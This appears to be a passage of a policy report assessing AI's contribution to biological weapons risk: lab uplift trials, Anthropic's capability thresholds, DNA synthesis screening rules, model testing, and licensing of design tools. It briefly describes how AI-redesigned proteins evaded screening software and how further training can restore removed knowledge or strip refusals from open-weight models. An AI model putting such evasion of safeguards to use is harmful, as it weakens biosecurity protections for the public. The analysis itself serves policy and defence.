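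The same model can substantially improve a plan while making little difference to whether a beginner can carry out the work. Zhang and colleagues mention that Anthropic's own tests of Claude 4 found notable uplift in planning to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Participants in the laboratory trial also had access to Opus 4.

The models in the trial are now well out of date. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the trial ended, and developers have released several generations of models since. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, two obstacles that a real attacker would face. Measuring today's models would take a new trial. METR would like one about every six months, and notes that the 2025 trial cost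 $1.9 million, less than one of the leading biology benchmarks cost.

There is also a gap in the evidence on people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university-level biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Companies have to decide on safeguards before such trials are available. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which it describes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1. A model reaches "CB-1" when it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and "CB-2" when it can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty".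 Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported the same conclusion about that model.

The CB-1 judgement is compatible with the laboratory trial because it concerns models more than a year newer, and because "meaningfully help" is a lower bar than a statistically significant rise in the number of novices who finish. The judgement also resembles a prediction Drexel and Withers quote from July 2023, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Congress there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale biological attack. On Anthropic's own assessment, part of this has come true. But making an agent is only one part of an attack. Drexel and Withers note that attackers would still face other significant hurdles, and the less worried experts they describe point to the difficulty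 of storing and spreading a weapon.

In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Expert teams had 16 hours to work on difficult scientific problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. MCNAIR, in an outside review of the earlier decision on Mythos 5.1, noted that the decision depended on evaluations that require a great deal of human work.

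The wording of the threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that CB-2 used to describe a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Anthropic calls the new wording a clarification. However, it wrote that an earlier model, Mythos 5, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards. That sounds close to the old description, yet Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell below the new one. A model judged to be below CB-2 may therefore still give experts significant help.

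### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. If making a biological weapon depends on it, improving written instructions will give an untrained person only limited help.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University who wrote *Barriers to Bioweapons*, took a skeptical position at CNAS's launch event for the report on August 21, 2024. According to Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024), she objected to the impression that the information AI provides makes biological weapons easy to produce, and said producing them is "very complex, very complicated". In this view, governments should understand what biological AI models can do before they regulate them.

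In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also report that all three of the 2024 models they conversed with gave accurate guidance for producing a live virus. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person toward a biological weapon.

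Their example shows that a determined amateur can sometimes learn difficult technical work, but it involved chemistry rather than living cells, and one success doesn't show how many others failed. The conversations show what a model can tell someone who asks good questions. In the trial a year later, novices with newer models often got wrong answers.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organization SecureBio, say the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid, in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

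The trial partly supports both sides. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because students usually learn sterile technique and how to judge cells by eye from a teacher. Yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it without a teacher or AI, so Jia and colleagues seem to be right about skills of this kind. But only nine of the 153 participants completed the whole core sequence, so being able to learn each basic technique does not mean being able to combine them.

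In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined how much of this failure was due to a lack of skill. Their team from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one core task, joining pieces of DNA. Before starting, participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones and used those, often after bad advice from the AI. Only 29 had a combination that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

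Of the people with a workable plan, 41 percent succeeded, which makes the practical barrier look lower than it did at first. That rate may be somewhat inflated, since people who chose a workable plan may also have been better at the practical work. Even so, 17 of the 29 failed. Bad advice and inexperience both held people back, and better models can remove much of the bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make the mistakes the team studied and handle badly written questions better. However, the UK's AI Security Institute found that models still struggled to design plasmids, small rings of DNA, from start to finish, even though they had become better at answering biology questions (EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported the finding in October).

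Ouagrham-Gormley's caution still applies to the full process of making a usable weapon, which no public trial has tested. But treating inexperience as a dependable safeguard would be unwise, since eight weeks of unsupervised practice can partly overcome it.

### Cloud labs and automation

A person who lacks practical skill could also have an automated lab run the experiments. Drexel and Withers note that most cloud labs, but not all, screen orders for malicious activity. At the launch event, Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security raised the possibility that someone could use remote or automated labs to try to make a new pathogen by trial and error, with less expertise than they would otherwise need.

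AI can now do part of the work of running such equipment. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write code for liquid-handling robots, and every agent outperformed the median expert. In three experiments, they then ran code from OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a real robot, which assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Joining DNA was one of the tasks that most novices failed in the 2025 trial.

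This is real progress on the second capability, and it means that a trial in which people do everything by hand may understate what a novice could achieve with a robot. However, it covers one routine procedure in a working laboratory and does not show that an untrained customer could get a dangerous project through a commercial cloud lab.

### Genetic susceptibility and virus engineering

The other two capabilities would mostly help actors who already have experts. If scientists understood precisely why some people are more vulnerable to a disease, a state might in theory be able to design a weapon that harmed another population and largely spared its own. That would remove the main reason Drexel and Withers give for expecting states to hold back. They call the idea speculative and note that the technical problems may be unsolvable.

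Neither the 2025 laboratory trial nor *ABC-Bench* measures progress toward it. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) provides indirect evidence, describing AI biological models as limited in how accurately they can predict the way a pathogen causes disease. If models struggle to predict this in general, predicting how it differs between groups of people should be even harder.

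Precise engineering of viruses could produce pathogens that spread more easily and kill more people than natural ones. The AI systems most relevant to this risk are biological design tools, specialized models that predict or design biological molecules or sequences. According to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), these tools can design new proteins and predict how genetic changes will affect an organism.

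Language models can now operate these tools on a user's behalf, so the user may need less specialist training. In *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a test run entirely on computers, AI agents produced designs that scored as riskier when they had biological tools and several rounds to use them. The test cannot separate the tools' contribution from the agent's, and a risky score does not establish that a design would work in a living organism. Making the designs to find out would create the danger researchers are trying to measure, so public evidence on this capability will probably remain indirect.

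## The biological recommendations and what became of them

Drexel and Withers thought AI had so far changed biological risk only marginally, but they didn't conclude that governments should wait. In its announcement of the report, CNAS (2024) called the threat of AI-powered biological catastrophes "largely speculative" and added that existing safeguards already needed significant updates. The CNAS report makes five recommendations:

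- strengthen screening by cloud labs and by companies that make DNA to order
- regularly test what foundation models could contribute at every stage of making and using a biological weapon
- invest in technical safeguards for foundation models
- make government spending on biodefense more flexible
- in the long term, consider licensing a narrow set of biological design tools, if potentially catastrophic capabilities begin to appear

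By December 2026, the US government had made the most progress on the first, though only for DNA and not for cloud labs.

### Screening DNA orders

A dangerous design on a computer can't harm anyone until someone makes it, and most researchers order their DNA from a company. In synthesis screening, the company verifies the customer's identity and uses software to compare the order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software flags an order, staff can ask what it is for, refuse it or report it.

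*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts that companies began developing screening software in the mid-2000s, after scientists synthesized poliovirus in 2002. Its use was voluntary. In April 2024, four months before the CNAS report, the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research, but suppliers largely vouched for themselves. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace this framework. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that the replacement appeared on November 5, 2026, 15 months late.

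The new policy is considerably stronger. Researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from suppliers on a public list. The Department of Health and Human Services will maintain the list, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). Listed suppliers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, through software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's laboratory, must refuse any job that verified software has not authorized, apart from limited offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count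 against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Independent verification matters because AI can make screening harder. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign proteins of concern so that existing screening software failed to recognize some of them. Software makers then patched their products. In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) tested four patched programs on short pieces of redesigned sequences. Two detected them robustly without further changes, exceeding the US framework's requirements, and the other two improved after upgrades. The fixes seem to have worked, but Horvitz still considers new methods urgent because the design tools keep improving.

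One such method is to predict what a sequence would do, instead of checking whether it resembles something on a list. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends that the government fund this. Another is for AI tools to mark their designs as they generate them. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a proof of concept from Google DeepMind that watermarks AI-generated proteins without degrading their function. A watermark would help only with designs from tools that add one.

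### Who the screening rules leave out

The policy's most serious weakness is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, and a person planning an attack is unlikely to have a federal research grant. Another Belfer Center report from 2026, *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, states that screening "does not bind the full private market", and this remains true after November. Suppliers that also sell to federally funded researchers may decide to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost.

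*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026) quotes biosecurity experts from *Science*'s coverage, who were positive but had reservations. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expected the policy to make misuse harder, but found some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States, does not cover the many synthesizers already in use, and does nothing about dangerous work that requires no synthetic DNA. Gronvall still considers screening necessary, as one measure among many. That seems right, because screening that stops some attackers and alerts the FBI to others is useful even if a few get past it.

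The rules could also spread beyond the United States without a treaty. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to American customers. The Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 would require suppliers of sequences that could recreate dangerous pathogens to verify customers and report suspicious transactions.

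Only Congress can close the domestic gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to regulate the industry. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it would apply to all suppliers that sell to US customers and check them with audits and simulated attacks. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31 and went to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). The House passed a different bill, H.R. 3029, in July, but the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation* describes it as a plan for voluntary standards.

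The lack of a law is not due to industry resistance. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial reason to support a law, since they compete with firms that save money by not screening. NTI hopes that Congress will merge the Senate bill with H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027.

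Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, suggest that success would mean more than 80 percent of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent identifying dangerous sequences in realistic tests. DNA would also have to stay cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers.

Cloud labs have received much less attention, although Drexel and Withers put them in the same recommendation. The November policy governs purchases of DNA and synthesizers but does not appear to regulate which experiments a cloud lab may run for a customer. The summary of *Deterrence by Resilience* recommends biosafety rules for all laboratories, including cloud labs, with stricter rules for riskier work.

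### Government testing of foundation models

Drexel and Withers want assessments to cover the "full bioweapons lifecycle", from first plans to the storage and spread of a finished weapon. A model might help with some stages but not others, and an attacker has to complete all of them.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, is the natural place for this work, but the government has not made CAISI's biological tests compulsory. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues point out that this review is voluntary and covers only cybersecurity. The federal government therefore has no formal process for reviewing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

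CAISI's resources are also in doubt. BABL AI's *AI Report Warns Falling Barriers Could Put Bioterrorism Within Reach* summarizes a call for Congress to fund the biosecurity work of CAISI and its parent agency, NIST, and for CAISI to lead evaluations of biological AI tools. NIST must now also verify screening software, "subject to the availability of funding", and Endy is not sure the money will arrive.

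State and European laws go further, though none requires tests of every stage:

- California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including biological ones. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent. Penalties reach $1 million per violation. Developers choose their own tests.
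- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also requires published safety frameworks, and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
- The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate those risks and test the models against simulated attacks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026).

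The European rules come closest to what Drexel and Withers asked for, because they require testing and let a government check the results. In the United States, companies still mostly judge their own models. They can also change their commitments, as Anthropic did in February 2026, when it dropped promises to pause development in favor of reporting and plans for reducing risk. The state laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and its proposal included no safeguards against biological risks.

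A practical objection to this recommendation is that nobody can test the whole path to a weapon without building one. But testers can study the stages separately with harmless substitutes, as the 2025 laboratory trial did for part of the process. A government could also use classified knowledge of past attempts, which companies lack, to decide which stages matter most. Interpreting the results would still take a good deal of judgement, particularly about how the stages fit together.

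### Technical safeguards and open-weight models

When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can filter dangerous questions and answers, watch for suspicious use, and reserve sensitive abilities for vetted customers. OpenAI took the last approach in May 2026 with GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that the company restricts public access to the model and sponsors its use by vetted biodefense organizations, the US government and allied governments.

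These guardrails do not cover open-weight models, because requests to a downloaded model never pass through the developer's filters. The user can also train the model further, which may stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

The other safeguards that Drexel and Withers recommend act on the model itself, so in principle they could protect open-weight models too. One is "unlearning", further training that removes a particular area of knowledge from a finished model. They also ask for new ways to handle hazardous information in training. One such approach is to leave the information out from the start, as NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) suggests for data on viruses and toxins.

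The developers of Evo 1, an open-weight model trained on genetic sequences, excluded information about some viruses from its training data so that it would not generate dangerous ones. Other researchers later trained the published model on the kind of data it lacked, and its ability to predict dangerous viral traits improved significantly. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues conclude that withholding data is not enough once the weights are public. Unlearning has the same weakness, since more training can restore what earlier training removed.

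Filtering may still be worthwhile, because reversing it requires suitable data, computing power and some expertise, which would deter many novices. It protects least against skilled people, who are also the most able to use a biological design tool. The experiment also does not establish how well filtering would work in a language model, because Evo 1 is a specialized model.

Safeguards also hinder legitimate users, because a model that won't answer questions about pathogens, or has little information about them, is less useful for developing vaccines. Vetted access reduces this problem for established institutions, but it is less help to a small laboratory or a researcher in a country the company knows little about.

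### Flexible biodefense

Prevention will not stop every attack or accident, and natural outbreaks will continue. A stockpile of one vaccine is of little use against an unexpected pathogen. Flexible defenses are ones that officials can redirect, such as wastewater monitoring that can detect unfamiliar microbes, vaccine technologies that scientists can adapt to a new virus, and factories contracted to switch production in an emergency.

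Federal policy on this has been inconsistent since 2024. In August 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services said it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth almost $500 million. Scientists can adapt mRNA vaccines quickly by changing their genetic sequence, so the decision reduced flexibility in particular. The department said it preferred vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate. A year later, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that growing fears about AI had led the administration to revive biosecurity work after deep cuts to the departments responsible.

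The clearest new policies concern prevention. Besides the screening policy, the White House issued rules on high-risk life sciences research in July 2026. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the rules hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting risky work. They address the risk of accidents by well-meaning scientists, which Drexel and Withers thought policymakers had underestimated, but they do not help a government respond to an outbreak.

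Outside experts still see large gaps in detection and response. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a trust fund for early warning, with money released automatically in an emergency, and a reserve of private laboratories and factories modeled on the airlines' agreement to lend aircraft to the military. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council was still calling for investment in surveillance and medical countermeasures.

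Preparedness is expensive even in years without an emergency, which makes its funding easy to cut. But the same monitoring and factories would also help in a natural pandemic or after a laboratory accident, so this recommendation depends less on predictions about AI than most of the others do.

### Licensing biological design tools

A licensing regime would require people to get official permission before developing, distributing or using certain tools. Drexel and Withers suggest it only conditionally and for a narrow set of tools, because they considered the most dangerous design capabilities still speculative. The tools also have great value for medicine. Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* that the same predictive accuracy can speed up work on both vaccines and pathogens.

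The report is less clear about when the condition would be met. Its summary recommends considering a license if catastrophic capabilities "begin to materialize". Its introduction recommends that policymakers prepare for one now and act if tools "begin to approach" such capabilities, which would allow earlier action. Based on the capabilities the report recommends monitoring, a plausible trigger would be a tool that could reliably design a virus to be more contagious or more lethal, or to harm one population more than another. A government would have to judge this from indirect evidence, such as how well the tool performs on harmless substitutes.

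No government appears to have introduced such a license. The EU's draft Biotech Act comes closest, but developers would not need permission in advance. It would create an advisory group to monitor biological AI models throughout their lifecycle, which could alert EU institutions if it suspected a "biological systemic risk". In the United States, an October 2024 national security memorandum directed NIST to develop voluntary standards for publishing biological models, and the Trump administration left the memorandum in place. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier* recommends federal licenses for sensitive laboratory equipment, but not for software.

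Licensing would burden research, much of which depends on open tools. AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the structure of proteins and other molecules, was at first available to outside scientists only through a website. After heavy criticism, the company released the code and gave noncommercial researchers the model's parameters on request. A license would add paperwork and delay, which small university groups would find harder to handle than a large company would.

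On the other hand, licensing that begins after the trigger may come too late. If the first tool with a catastrophic capability is an open-weight model, people will already have copies, and no later rule can recall them. Developers are doing little voluntarily to prevent this. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues cite a review of about 370 biological AI models by the research organization Epoch AI, which found that fewer than 3 percent of the accompanying publications documented any safeguards.

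Recent proposals fall between open release and a license. In January 2026, NTI set out a system of "managed access" with four levels of risk. The riskier the tool, the more a host would check the user, their institution and their project. In February, university researchers proposed a similar system for biological data in *Science*, with five levels and no restrictions at the lowest. Most developers lack the money and staff to run such a system, so Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the government to provide a shared platform.

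Waiting for evidence makes more sense before restricting the use of these tools than before restricting the publication of their weights, because a government can tighten rules on use later but cannot reverse publication. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend that developers of the most advanced design tools assess the risks before releasing weights. These assessments could begin before any trigger is met, and would burden researchers much less than a general license.

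### The trilateral dialogue's proposals

CNAS and INHR, an organization with a branch in Geneva, jointly host a dialogue on military AI among experts from the United States, China and other countries. In May 2024 the dialogue convened a working group on AI and biology, which met throughout 2025, including in Geneva and Shanghai. The group's work led to INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, which contains 20 proposals. CNAS experts helped draft them, but CNAS as an institution does not endorse proposals.

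The working group agrees with Drexel and Withers on screening and testing, and is more specific about both. It wants screening policies to cover DNA manufacturers, their customers and the makers of benchtop synthesizers. It says governments should require regular safety evaluations for the most serious risks and be able to run their own. It also says testers should examine how AI models, robots and other tools work together, but should not make dangerous designs in a laboratory to prove that the designs work.

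The group asks governments to consider limiting access to the weights of certain models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data, and to consider mandates where competition keeps companies from adopting good practices voluntarily. It does not propose a licensing regime by name, and it says little about vaccines or other biodefense. Its international proposals include sharing information about threats and giving members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, a source of scientific advice on AI.

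Fifteen organizations endorsed the proposals. At least four are wholly or partly based in China, including Tianjin University's biosafety center and Concordia AI. These groups cannot bind the Chinese government, but Chinese companies release many of the most capable open-weight models, so any limit on publishing weights would need support in China to be effective.
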